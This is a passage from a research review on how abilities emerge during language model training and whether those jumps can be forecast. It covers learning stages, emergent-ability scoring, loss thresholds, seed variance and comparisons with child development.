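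The analysis of training applies only to two-layer networks, although Zhang and colleagues found similar stages when they simulated some deeper ones. The theory implies that an untested skill should emerge later if it requires more units. But nobody knows how many attention heads a model needs to plan a journey or keep track of someone's false belief. Inferring the number from how late the skill appears would make the prediction circular. The training data also matter, because a pattern's strength is an average over the training examples and generally increases if more of them contain the pattern.

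A task can also be easier to learn because learning part of it already improves the network's predictions. Abbe, Boix Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD Learning on Neural Networks*, measure this with the leap, which is roughly the largest number of new inputs that a network has to discover at once. Suppose each input is either 1 or −1. The product x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 3, because knowing only one or two of the inputs doesn't help predict the answer. The sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 1, because the network can discover the inputs one at a time.

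The researchers conjecture that learning time grows approximately as d^max(leap, 2), where d is the total number of inputs, and they prove a version of this for certain functions and two-layer networks. With 100 inputs, the formula gives a million for the product and 10,000 for the sum, so the sum would be about 100 times faster to learn, even though it contains the product.

### Skills that build on other skills

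*Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (Chen et al., 2023) represents the relations between skills as a graph. An arrow from skill A to skill B means that including A in the training reduces the data a model needs to learn B. The skills are independent if the graph has no arrows, while in a complete graph every skill affects every other and the best way to teach any of them is to sample the training data at random.

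Dividing a dataset into arbitrary groups can also produce a complete graph, so the graph is informative only if the skills are well defined. Chen and colleagues found useful divisions in three-digit addition, a synthetic reasoning task and a collection of written instructions. With a fixed amount of training, models sometimes learned a skill faster from a mixture of skills than from that skill alone.

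This is better evidence of dependence than the order in which skills emerge, because the researchers changed the training and measured the effect. But an arrow from A to B doesn't make A a prerequisite, and a model might learn B first because B is much more common. Stronger forms of dependence may exist. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which broad training could provide the prerequisites for a narrow skill. If so, training only on examples of the target skill could make that skill harder to learn.

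A graph predicts little about a skill that isn't in it. To add the skill, researchers would have to measure its relation to each of the others, which takes a lot of training. Even for the 91 tasks of Liu and colleagues, a full graph would require testing 8,190 possible arrows.

In 2023, Arora and Goyal proposed a different framework, which, as Michaud and colleagues describe it, treats predicting text as a task that requires combining several skills. There are about 41 billion ways to choose four skills from 1,000, so a model that can handle most of these combinations is unlikely to have been trained on each one.

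A model could get better at combining skills without practising the combinations, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose it applies each skill correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent. It will then succeed at 66% of tasks that need four skills. If further training halves its error rate to 5%, it will succeed about as often at tasks that need eight. Halving the error rate on single skills therefore roughly doubles the number of skills the model can combine at the same success rate.

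The same arithmetic can make a model pass tests of the parts of a task before it passes a test of the whole. If a model scores 85% on each of two parts, it passes both at a threshold of 80%, but its expected score on the combination is 72%. The combination will emerge later even if learning the parts didn't help the model learn to combine them. This could explain some of the order that Liu and colleagues found between simple and composite tasks.

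On this view, developers could estimate a model's performance on an untested composite skill from its performance on the parts. The estimate would fail if combining the parts required a further skill, or if one error made others more likely. For instance, an agent that misreads the result of its first tool call may get every later step wrong.

### Stages in the shape of the loss

Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, offers another account of why learning might occur in stages. Its main quantity, the local learning coefficient λ, is defined at a local minimum of the loss. The volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of that minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε gets smaller.

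With a single weight w and a loss of w², the loss is within ε of its minimum when w lies between −√ε and √ε, so λ is 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, which is flatter near its minimum, λ is 1/4. A solution with a low λ is simple in the sense that many small changes to the weights barely affect it.

The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which assigns probabilities to all possible weights and updates them as it sees more examples. After n examples, it prefers the region of weights with the lowest free energy. Leaving out smaller terms, the free energy is

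F = nℓ + λ log n,

where ℓ is the average loss. The first term penalises errors and the second penalises complexity. As n grows, the first term grows faster, so the learner will eventually accept more complexity in return for a lower loss.

Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 10, while solution B has a loss of 0.49 and a λ of 30. After 10,000 examples, F is about 5,092 for A and 5,176 for B, so A is more probable because its F is lower. After 30,000 examples, F is about 15,103 for A and 15,009 for B, so B is more probable. The change occurs at around 19,800 examples, and it is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on F. The data affect the timing in this theory too. If examples required B's additional skill twice as often, B's advantage in loss would double to 0.02, and the change would occur at around 9,100 examples.

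In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues looked for stages in a two-layer transformer with about 3 million parameters. They estimated λ throughout training by sampling weights near those of each checkpoint and recording how much the loss increased. They placed a boundary between stages wherever the estimate briefly levelled off. The table below combines their description of the stages with figures from an earlier version of the paper, *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*.

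| End of stage (training step) | Change in loss | Change in λ | Main development |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Bigram statistics |
| 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common n-grams |
| 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 | Previous-token heads |
| 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 | Induction heads |
| 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 | None named |

A previous-token head passes information about each token to the one after it. An induction head uses this information to find the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, and predicts that it will come next. For example, once "Ms Okafor" has appeared in a text, the model can complete a later "Ms" with "Okafor". The two types of head form an induction circuit, which helps the model learn from its prompt without changing its weights.

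In this circuit, the induction head depends on the previous-token head's output, so no change to the training text should reverse the order in which they form. The two stages in which the circuit formed account for only 13% of the total fall in loss, so a developer who watched the loss alone could easily miss them.

One objection is that these stages are only roughly discrete. Hoogland and colleagues found the boundaries by smoothing the curve of λ and choosing a threshold for how flat it had to be, and a different threshold could produce a different number of stages. They also expect the changes to be more gradual in larger models. A second objection is that gradient descent, the usual training method, is not Bayesian learning, and they describe the connection between the two as an analogy.

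They reply that a boundary requires only a brief pause, and that most of the stages coincide with changes in the model's predictions or attention heads, which they measured separately. Training runs from other random starting points produced similar divisions. This is good evidence of a repeatable sequence in a small transformer, but not of the sudden qualitative change that van der Maas and Molenaar required of a stage.

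Test scores can also make a gradual change look sudden. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes models that gradually built up internal features before suddenly mastering a task. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports that features in language models kept developing from detectors of particular tokens into more abstract ones after accuracy had levelled off.

Singular learning theory is of limited use for forecasting an untested skill, because a developer would need to know the loss and the λ of a solution that the model has not yet found.

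### What forms inside the model

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) followed individual features in much larger models. A feature is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to something recognisable, such as plural nouns. They used a crosscoder, a second network that breaks down the activity of several checkpoints into one shared list of features. With it, they measured how strongly each feature was present at 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, which have 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters.

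Most features began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2 billion tokens. Before then, the models had mainly learned the frequencies of words and word pairs. In the larger model, previous-token features appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Hoogland and colleagues found the same order in their small transformer. Some features formed abruptly and others gradually, so Ge and colleagues' results do not settle the dispute over whether stages are discrete.

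More complex features tended to appear later, but the link was too weak to help much in predicting when a given feature would appear. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, rated the complexity of 100 features from 1, for a feature that responds to a single word, to 5, for one that responds to a theme in many contexts. The correlation between these ratings and the time at which each feature was strongest was r = 0.31, so the ratings explain less than 10% of the variation in timing.

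The features affect behaviour. To complete "The teachers near the desk" with "are", a model has to ignore "desk" and match the verb to the plural "teachers". Removing a few dozen of the most important features was enough to disrupt the model's performance. Features for plural nouns appeared before features that mark the end of a phrase such as "near the desk". However, Ge and colleagues studied only Pythia models and simple tasks, and they did not test whether the later features would still appear without the early ones.

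### Changing the order of the text

Elgaar and Amiri tested whether rearranging the training text, without changing its contents, would affect the order in which skills arise. The total frequency of each skill was therefore the same in every version, and only the timing differed.

The finished models were tested on BLiMP, a set of paired sentences that differ in one point of grammar. A model is correct if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence, such as "Ana found the book that Tom might sell" rather than "Ana found what Tom might sell the book". On pairs like this one, models trained on text sorted by verb variety scored about 9 percentage points higher on average than models trained on the same text in random order. The gain was largest in models with 14 to 70 million parameters, and absent at 410 million. The same sorting improved scores on causative verbs by 4 to 5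 points.

Sorting by word frequency lowered scores by about 14 points on sentences with phrases such as "at least" and "at most", and by 3 or 4 points on two other types. Sorting by the age at which people learn words had no consistent effect. Most grammatical skills hardly changed under any of the orders.

These results fit the idea that total frequency matters more than timing, but they don't test it directly. A score at the end of training doesn't show when a model acquired a skill, so the model could have learned two skills in a different order without affecting the final result. In the smaller models, random order also led to a late rise in loss, so sorting may have kept the models from losing a skill rather than helped them learn it. Elgaar and Amiri found the shared sequence of internal states in their smallest models, which have 14 million parameters.

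Sorting the training data also changed the point in training at which the models saw each kind of text. In the version sorted by word frequency, more of the code came early, more of the medical abstracts in the middle and more of the general web text late. Elgaar and Amiri therefore do not attribute the effects to linguistic difficulty alone.

### The task or the data

Only the simplest version of the quantization model explains the order by the data alone. The induction circuit is the clearest example of an order that depends on the task and the design of the network. The other explanations involve both the data and the task or network. In Zhang and colleagues' theory, the data determine how strong a pattern is, but the network's design determines how many units it needs to represent that pattern. In singular learning theory, a complex solution becomes worthwhile sooner if the skill is used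 more often. Skill graphs can include dependencies that would exist with any training text, as well as ones that reflect how a particular dataset presents the skills.

The effects of frequency and simplicity are hard to separate in existing models, because simple patterns are often also common. A single word always occurs at least as often as any longer phrase that contains it, so either cause could lead a model to learn word frequencies before bigrams, and bigrams before longer sequences. Developers also tend to train on similar web text, so their models could learn skills in similar orders even if frequency were the only cause.

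Comparing Amber and Crystal comes closer to testing whether the order depends on the training data, because they learned the 91 tasks in similar orders from very different text. But most of those tasks concern words and facts, whose relative frequencies may have been similar in both texts, and tasks that both models failed could have raised the correlation. A better experiment would train the same model on several mixtures of text and test skills that are simple but rare, or complex but common. If two skills changed places when the mixture changed, their order would depend on the data.

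Developers already make large changes to the training mixture when they add recordings of agents at work, and agent performance can then jump. On the frequency account, this data should bring forward skills that appear often in the recordings, such as formatting a tool call. It should not let a model skip a true prerequisite, although it might teach the prerequisite alongside the later skill.

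## Whether jumps in ability are regular enough to forecast from

To forecast from stages, a developer has to know both what the next stage will contain and when it will begin. Liu and colleagues found a shared order, but its timing varied between models, so the order alone does not predict when the next stage will begin. If a skill improves gradually, developers can extend the curve from weaker models to stronger ones, but if scores stay near zero and then jump, they need another measure that changes steadily before the jump.

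### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) drew attention to such jumps. It called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and compared finished models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. On a test of simple arithmetic, such as three-digit addition, models in the GPT-3 family scored close to zero until about 2 × 10²² operations, when scores rose sharply. In the LaMDA family the rise came at about 10²³ operations, five times as many, so the threshold in one family was a poor guide to the other.

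The Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, shows how a forecast could go wrong. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size, and its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the reason. PaLM, a later model, scored above chance without the changes they had proposed, after training with about eight times as much compute as GPT-3. Wei and colleagues warned that better training data can lower the scale at which an ability appears.

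### How the scoring can produce a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. A model's loss per token tends to fall smoothly as the model gets larger. If the loss on the correct token is ℓ, the model gives that token probability p = e^(−ℓ). Many tests count an answer as correct only if every token is right. For a ten-token answer with independent errors, the probability of that is p¹⁰.

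The table below shows an invented family of models whose loss per token halves each time their size increases tenfold.

| Relative size | Loss per token | p | Whole answer correct (p¹⁰) | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 45% | 0.03% | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 67% | 1.8% | 3.3 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 82% | 14% | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 90% | 37% | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 61% | 0.5 |

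The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but the share of correct answers stays near zero for the first two models and then climbs. On a test with 100 questions, the smallest model would usually score exactly zero, although it gets almost half of the tokens right.

Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits in the same outputs, the jumps disappeared. When they used more test questions, even the small models scored above chance on complete answers. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, they found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, which both give full marks or none.

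A developer who can extrapolate p can therefore calculate when complete answers will start to be correct. The calculation is only approximate because errors are not really independent.

With a threshold of 80%, a task with one-token answers emerges when per-token accuracy, p, reaches 80%, but a task with ten-token answers emerges only when p reaches about 98%. In the invented family, reaching 98% takes a model about 2,000 times larger, even if each model is equally accurate per token on both tasks. Liu and colleagues also required exact matches, so answer length, rather than stages of ability, may explain part of the order they found.

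### A threshold in the loss

Wei and colleagues had already noticed that on six emergent tasks the loss on the correct answer improved while scores were still flat, but they pointed out that this did not let them predict when the scores would rise. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) proposes using pretraining loss to locate that point. It suggests that an ability appears when this loss falls below a certain value, whatever the model's size.

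"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" describes models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the same English and Chinese text for up to 3 trillion tokens and tested about every 43 billion tokens. On eight of twelve datasets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four contained exam questions and school mathematics problems, in English and in Chinese. On these, all three models performed at chance level until their loss reached about 2.2, and then began to improve. At the same loss, models of different sizes had nearly the same scores.

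On this account, a small model that trains for long enough should acquire an ability at the same loss as a large one. Size matters because it affects how low the loss can go. For a fixed amount of training text, Du and colleagues use the formula

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α,

where N is the number of parameters, L∞ is the loss that remains however large the model is, and N₀ and α are constants. If the ability appears at a loss of η, the model needs at least N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/α) parameters.

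In an invented example where L∞ is 1.7, N₀ is 500 million, α is 0.3 and the threshold η is 2.2, the ability requires about 5 billion parameters. If more training text lowers L∞ to 1.6, the requirement falls to 2.7 billion. The result is also sensitive to the threshold. If L∞ stays at 1.7 but η is 2.1, the requirement rises to almost 11 billion.

Du and colleagues also tested whether the jumps came from the scoring. They found the same threshold when they measured the probability a model gave to the correct option, which can change smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues had used another continuous measure, the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so lower scores are better. Du and colleagues replied that this score can improve before a model has learned anything about the answers. On a question with four options, a model averages 1.5 if it puts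 all its confidence in a random option and 0.75 if it gives each option a probability of 25%, so it can halve its score just by becoming less confident.

Other replies to Schaeffer and colleagues concern what a model can compute. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer cannot solve without a minimum number of layers, whatever metric is used. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports sudden changes in several continuous measures at the same point in training. So some jumps are real, at least in small models and artificial tasks, and a better metric may not always reveal a smooth curve.

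The loss threshold is hard to use for forecasting because a developer can't find it until some model has crossed it. Du and colleagues trained another 28 models, with up to 6 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, and all of them scored close to chance on the four difficult datasets, so their scores could not have shown that the threshold was 2.2. That number also doesn't apply to other developers' models, since the loss depends on the training text and on how the model splits it into tokens.

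The claim that models with equal loss have equal abilities has held up better, provided the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which the claim held across changes in size, architecture and even tokenizer. But developers often change the data between models.

### Using fine-tuning to look ahead

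*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to estimate a threshold that no model has yet crossed. Fine-tuning is further training on a relatively small number of examples, here all from one task. A model that performs at chance with only a few examples in its prompt may do better after fine-tuning, and training on more examples makes this possible for weaker models. Fine-tuning therefore moves the jump to a higher loss that existing models can reach.

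The researchers describe the jump as a bend in a line. Performance stays at a floor B while the loss L is above a point E, and then rises in proportion to how far L is below E:

Performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B.

They then assume that E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D according to

E(D) = k(log D)^α + C.

They fit the constants to the results of many fine-tuning runs. To predict what happens without fine-tuning, they set D to the number of examples in the prompt.

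Suppose models start to improve at a loss of 2.33 when fine-tuned on 5,000 examples and at 2.21 when fine-tuned on 500. If α is 1, k is about 0.05 and C is about 1.9, so with five examples in the prompt the jump should come at a loss of 1.98. A developer whose best model has a loss of 2.1 could make this prediction before training a model that passes the test.

Snell and colleagues tried the method on four tasks. They made predictions using only checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model, then checked them against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On every task, the predicted point was within 0.1 nats of the true one. (A nat is the unit of loss calculated with natural logarithms, as in this report.) They then removed the stronger checkpoints to see how far ahead the method could predict.

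| Task | Furthest successful prediction, as a multiple of training compute |
|---|---|
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 4.3 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 3.9 |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) | 2.3 |
| Everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) | 1.9 |

This is the best evidence that developers can predict a jump before it happens, but the predictions extend only a little way ahead in training compute. By comparison, the GPT-3 models with 13 and 175 billion parameters differed by a factor of about 13, according to Wei and colleagues' figures. On GSM8K, one prediction from an intermediate checkpoint also narrowly failed, although predictions from weaker and stronger checkpoints succeeded.

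An error of 0.1 nats is equivalent to nearly a threefold error in model size, based on another forecast that Snell and colleagues made. This one was for APPS, a difficult set of programming problems that every LLaMA 2 model almost always failed. They predicted that the jump would come about 0.15 nats beyond the 70-billion-parameter model, which they converted to about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check the forecast, because no such model existed.

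The researchers themselves doubt the method would work as well for agents. An agent may have to combine many skills, and fine-tuning on a limited number of examples often does little to improve a model's general ability.

### Average scores and single tasks

Once models score above chance, developers can extrapolate much further, at least for some measures. Snell and colleagues mention that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's scores from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. In *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) used small models to predict the average error of larger ones across a set of tasks. These predictions were good, but predictions for single tasks were much noisier.

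Averaging would have this effect even if no single task were very predictable. If forecasts for 46 tasks each had a typical error of 8 percentage points, and the errors were independent, the forecast average would typically be off by only about 1.2 points. The errors would not cancel out if something affected all the tasks at once, such as a change in the training data.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined the 46 tasks used by Gadre and colleagues. On 18 of them (39%), the score rose predictably as the loss fell, following a simple curve that a developer could extend. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, varied too much, showed no trend or jumped.

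The pattern for a given task also depended on the experiment. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell irregularly in the data from Gadre and colleagues but followed a clean curve in another group's data, perhaps because the two groups used different numbers of answer options. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, which of two training collections appeared better depended on whether the researchers measured the loss on web text or computer code.

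The figure of 39% is probably not a fixed limit. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second group's data because the models' losses were too similar, and a trend appeared when the models covered a wider range. The models may also have been badly tuned. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that even the loss of small models followed no visible law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, at each size. With 256 combinations, an accurate law appeared in models with as few as 4 million parameters. However, this law describes the loss, and they assume that equal loss means equal ability. They also warn that extrapolation compounds small errors.

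A smooth loss curve can also hide sudden gains in single skills, as in the quantization model. If the loss on one in every 1,000 tokens suddenly fell from 5 to 1, the average would fall by just 0.004. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) separated changes in the loss by the direction in which the weights moved, then grouped examples whose loss changed in similar ways. In models of arithmetic and of English, it found groups that improved abruptly even though the overall curve didn't show it.

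### Training the same model again

The forecasts so far have assumed that a given model, trained on given data, will acquire a skill at a definite point. Researchers can test this by repeating a training run with a different seed, the number that determines random choices such as the starting weights. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 training runs to the Pythia family, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes, and found that training was largely stable.

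Single skills varied more. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested these models (14 to 410 million parameters) on one question at a time. One task was to continue a sequence of digits that had begun to repeat. At the smaller sizes, models from some seeds never learned to do this. At 160 and 410 million parameters, models from all ten seeds learned it, but at different points in training. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

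The probability of the correct digit also jumped from one checkpoint to the next, so the scoring rule does not explain the result. To find the cause, the researchers copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first checkpoint that succeeded into the checkpoint before it, which gave the earlier checkpoint most of the ability. A model therefore seems to acquire the skill when certain heads learn which tokens to attend to, and when this happens depends partly on chance.

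Chance can also affect the order in which models learn skills. Baherwani and colleagues trained small transformers to predict 16 binary digits, each of which depended on three input digits. Models with different random seeds learned to predict the 16 digits in different orders. The digits were equally common and about equally hard to predict, so little except chance could determine which came first. A developer may therefore be unable to tell which of two similarly difficult skills will come first in a particular run, even if models broadly learn easier tasks before harder ones.

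Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* how such variation can look like a threshold in size. They trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. The split remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure of error. No models below a minimum size succeeded, but above it the share of successful models rose gradually with size.

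The table below gives an invented example in which successful models score 80% and failed ones 5%.

| Size | Chance of success | Average over many seeds | One possible series of single runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 12.5% | 5% |
| 2 | 30% | 27.5% | 5% |
| 3 | 50% | 42.5% | 80% |
| 4 | 70% | 57.5% | 5% |
| 5 | 90% | 72.5% | 80% |

The average rises in a straight line, and only the chance of success changes with size. A developer who trained one model of each size might wrongly conclude that the ability appears at size 3, or that it is unstable.

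Pretraining a large model many times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random weights, and continued training with 80 different seeds. When a tenth of the training data came from MMLU, the smaller models split into two groups. One group scored near 0% because its models did not answer in the required format, and the other scored 25%, the chance level, or more. All the larger models were in the second group. This shows that seeds can matter in models of a practical size, but the models had already been pretrained, and the seeds mainly affected whether they learned to answer multiple-choice questions.

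Zhao and colleagues conclude that a forecast should have two parts, the probability that a model will acquire the skill and its score if it does. The first part is difficult to estimate for the largest models, because developers usually train only one model of that size. They can forecast that model's loss well and its average over many tasks fairly well, as long as they keep the data and methods the same. They can't reliably forecast when it will pass a particular test. If a stage is defined by a few such tests, its boundary is no more definite than theirs.

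## Human developmental stages and AI level schemes applied to models

Some researchers start with existing stages instead of looking for stages in a model's training. They take stages that psychologists proposed for children, or levels that AI developers have defined, and test which a model has reached. If such a scheme held for language models, a model's place on it would indicate what the model can already do and what it will learn next.

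### A cognitive age for GPT-4

*CogLM* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,220 multiple-choice questions on ten abilities from Piaget's theory. One first-stage question is whether a ball is still on the table after someone covers it with a cloth. In a third-stage question, the model has to work out when a plane took off, given its landing time and the length of the flight. In a fourth-stage question, it has to arrange activities in an order that follows several rules.

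The questions have between two and five options, so guessing works better on some than on others. To correct for this, the researchers gave each answer a score of

(x − 1/c) / (1 − 1/c),

where c is the number of options and x is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With four options, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1/3, so a model that guesses averages zero. The average over many questions is the calibrated accuracy. A model that answers 70% of four-option questions correctly has a calibrated accuracy of 60%.

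To convert these scores into ages, the researchers gave a shorter version of the test to people aged 6 to 20. They received 207 questionnaires and kept 141, rejecting those that people had finished in under ten minutes. They then used 80% of the results to fit the formula

age = b + w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + w₃A₃ + w₄A₄,

where A₁ to A₄ are the calibrated accuracies in the four stages. The weights were in the ratio 1 : 2.6 : 1.4 : 2.5. For the remaining questionnaires (about 28), the rank correlation between predicted and actual age was 0.94. The formula gave GPT-4 an age of 20.0, GPT-3.5 an age of 16.1 and an older model, OPT with 6.7 billion parameters, an age of 6.5. All three models date from 2023 or earlier.

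The published scores and ages imply that the constant b is about 3.7 years, so a model that guessed every answer would have a cognitive age of almost four, which makes the ages look less meaningful. The table below gives the approximate age of a hypothetical model that has mastered some of the stages and guesses on the rest.

| Stages mastered | Age according to the formula | Age at which children finish the last of these stages, according to Piaget |
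|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 13 | 7 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 16 | 11 or 12 |
| All four | 23 | – |

The formula also lets a high score in one stage make up for a low score in another. A model with perfect scores in stages 2 and 4 that guessed in stages 1 and 3 would get an age of about 17, even though it could only guess whether a covered ball is still there. Piaget's theory rules out this pattern of abilities in a person.

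### Whether the scores follow the stages

Wang and colleagues report that performance gradually declines from the earlier stages to the later ones, as it does in humans. GPT-4's averages for the four stages follow this pattern, at 97, 93, 83 and 73%, but the scores for individual abilities follow it less closely.

| Ability | Stage | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constancy of objects | 1 | 92.0 | 96.0 | 100.0 |
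| Early representation | 1 | 97.3 | 97.3 | 98.0 |
| Use of symbols | 2 | 90.6 | 96.0 | 96.1 |
| Empathy | 2 | 85.5 | 90.3 | 84.2 |
| Conservation | 3 | 65.9 | 90.4 | 98.2 |
| Induction | 3 | 64.0 | 78.7 | 91.6 |
| Reversibility | 3 | 61.3 | 78.7 | 92.0 |
| Hypothetico-deductive reasoning | 4 | 27.5 | 99.4 | 100.0 |
| Relations between propositions | 4 | 49.0 | 61.0 | 82.0 |
| Planning | 4 | 6.7 | 59.4 | 95.6 |

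GPT-4 scores highest on hypothetico-deductive reasoning, a fourth-stage ability, about 21 points above its scores on the third-stage abilities of reversibility and induction. The same ability was GPT-3.5's second-lowest score. The rank correlation between the two models' scores is 0.54, or 0.97 without this ability. Most of the order of abilities therefore carried over from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but it did not predict the largest improvement.

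The adults also break the order, scoring 100% on hypothetico-deductive reasoning and 84% on empathy. They presumably acquired both abilities long ago, so their scores reflect how hard or ambiguous the questions are. One empathy question asks what to give a cousin who likes outdoor sports, and people may reasonably disagree about the answer. A sample deduction question can be solved by looking up one fact after another: Anna is angry, the angry one is a swan, and the swan likes cats. Different questions about the same abilities could produce a different order.

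The researchers tested finished models and acknowledge that they did not look at different points in training. Even a perfect decline from stage to stage would therefore not show that any model had gone through the stages. The models also differ in size, training text and post-training, any of which could affect the results.

The evidence on post-training is unreliable. The researchers write that the chat version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 far outperforms the base model at every stage, but the two have identical scores in the full table in the appendix. At 7 billion parameters, the chat version has a higher overall score (31% against 21%), but its planning score is about zero, compared with 24% for the base model. Part of the difference may come from the test, because the researchers asked chat models for an answer but compared the probabilities of the options for base models.

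### Telling a model that it lacks an ability

Wang and colleagues also tested whether later abilities depend on earlier ones. They instructed GPT-3.5 to behave as if it lacked an ability, which they call erasing the ability. For example, they asked it to imagine being a child under two who does not understand that hidden objects still exist. The model then did worse on questions about other abilities and on school mathematics, and they concluded that advanced abilities rely on early ones.

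But a prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so the ability is still there. A model that plays a toddler convincingly will fail at mathematics whether or not its mathematical ability depends on knowing about hidden objects, because toddlers can't do mathematics. The experiment mainly tests how well GPT-3.5 follows instructions and what it has learned about children. Disabling attention heads, as Trott and his colleague did, is a better test of dependence because it changes the model's computation.

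*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes striking parallels between how models and children learn, based partly on similar evidence. In research it cites, models asked to write as children of different ages used more complex language as the age increased, with a spurt between the ages of one and two. The review suggests that the hierarchical structure of language may lead any learner along a similar path. That may be true, but role-play by a trained model is weak evidence for it, because a model, like a novelist, can imitate children of different ages without repeating their development.

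### Comparing checkpoints with children

Shah, Bhardwaj and Varma (2024), in *Development of Cognitive Intelligence in Pre-trained Language Models*, followed models through training. They tested 1,232 checkpoints of Pythia models, 154 from each of eight sizes, on four abilities:

- **Number.** People take longer to say which number is larger when the two are close, such as 8 and 9, than when they are far apart, such as 2 and 9. The researchers assumed that a model finds two numbers harder to tell apart if it represents them in similar ways, and measured whether closer numbers had more similar representations.
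- **Language.** The models had to prefer the grammatical sentence in each BLiMP pair.
- **Concepts.** People consider a pigeon a more typical bird than an ostrich. The researchers measured how closely the models' rankings of such examples matched those of people.
- **Fluid reasoning.** In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a person works out which shape is missing from a three-by-three grid. The models received a version in which numbers described the shapes.

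At every model size, each of the four abilities improved mainly within a limited period of training, between 100 million and 20 billion tokens. Language developed mostly between 250 million and 7 billion tokens, and fluid reasoning between 1 and 20 billion. Children also acquire language earlier, before they start school, while their fluid reasoning improves from elementary school through adolescence. Shah and colleagues describe this match as weak.

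The parallel with child development is weak partly because the two periods overlap between 1 and 7 billion tokens, and partly because, with only two abilities, a random order would match that of children half the time. The researchers also tested no children and instead compared the models with a general outline of human development.

Their tests would be little use for predicting how a model will perform as an agent, because they hardly separate weak models from strong ones. The fully trained Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters scored 83% on language and 76% on fluid reasoning. GPT-4, a far more capable model, scored 85% and 82%. The main period of improvement also ended after about 7% of Pythia's training. Language and fluid reasoning scores still rose somewhat after that, but the measures of number and concepts became unstable.

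The order may also be a product of the training data. Pythia models of every size were trained on the same text in the same sequence, so similar results across sizes can't rule this out. Shah and colleagues consider it unlikely, but *The potential -- and the pitfalls -- of using pre-trained language models* (2025) lists it among the unresolved problems.

Even a close match between learning curves would not show that models and children develop for the same reasons. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) argues that researchers would need to change the training method, the order of the data or the model's design, and check whether development changes as the theory predicts. Elgaar and Amiri changed the order of the text but tested grammar only after training had finished.

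### Abilities that infants have and models lack

If later abilities require earlier ones, a model that can work out what someone intends should also understand that hidden objects still exist. In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this on 230 models that process images and text. The open-source models had between 1 and 110 billion parameters. "Core knowledge" is the basic understanding of objects, space, number and other people that humans have from very early childhood.

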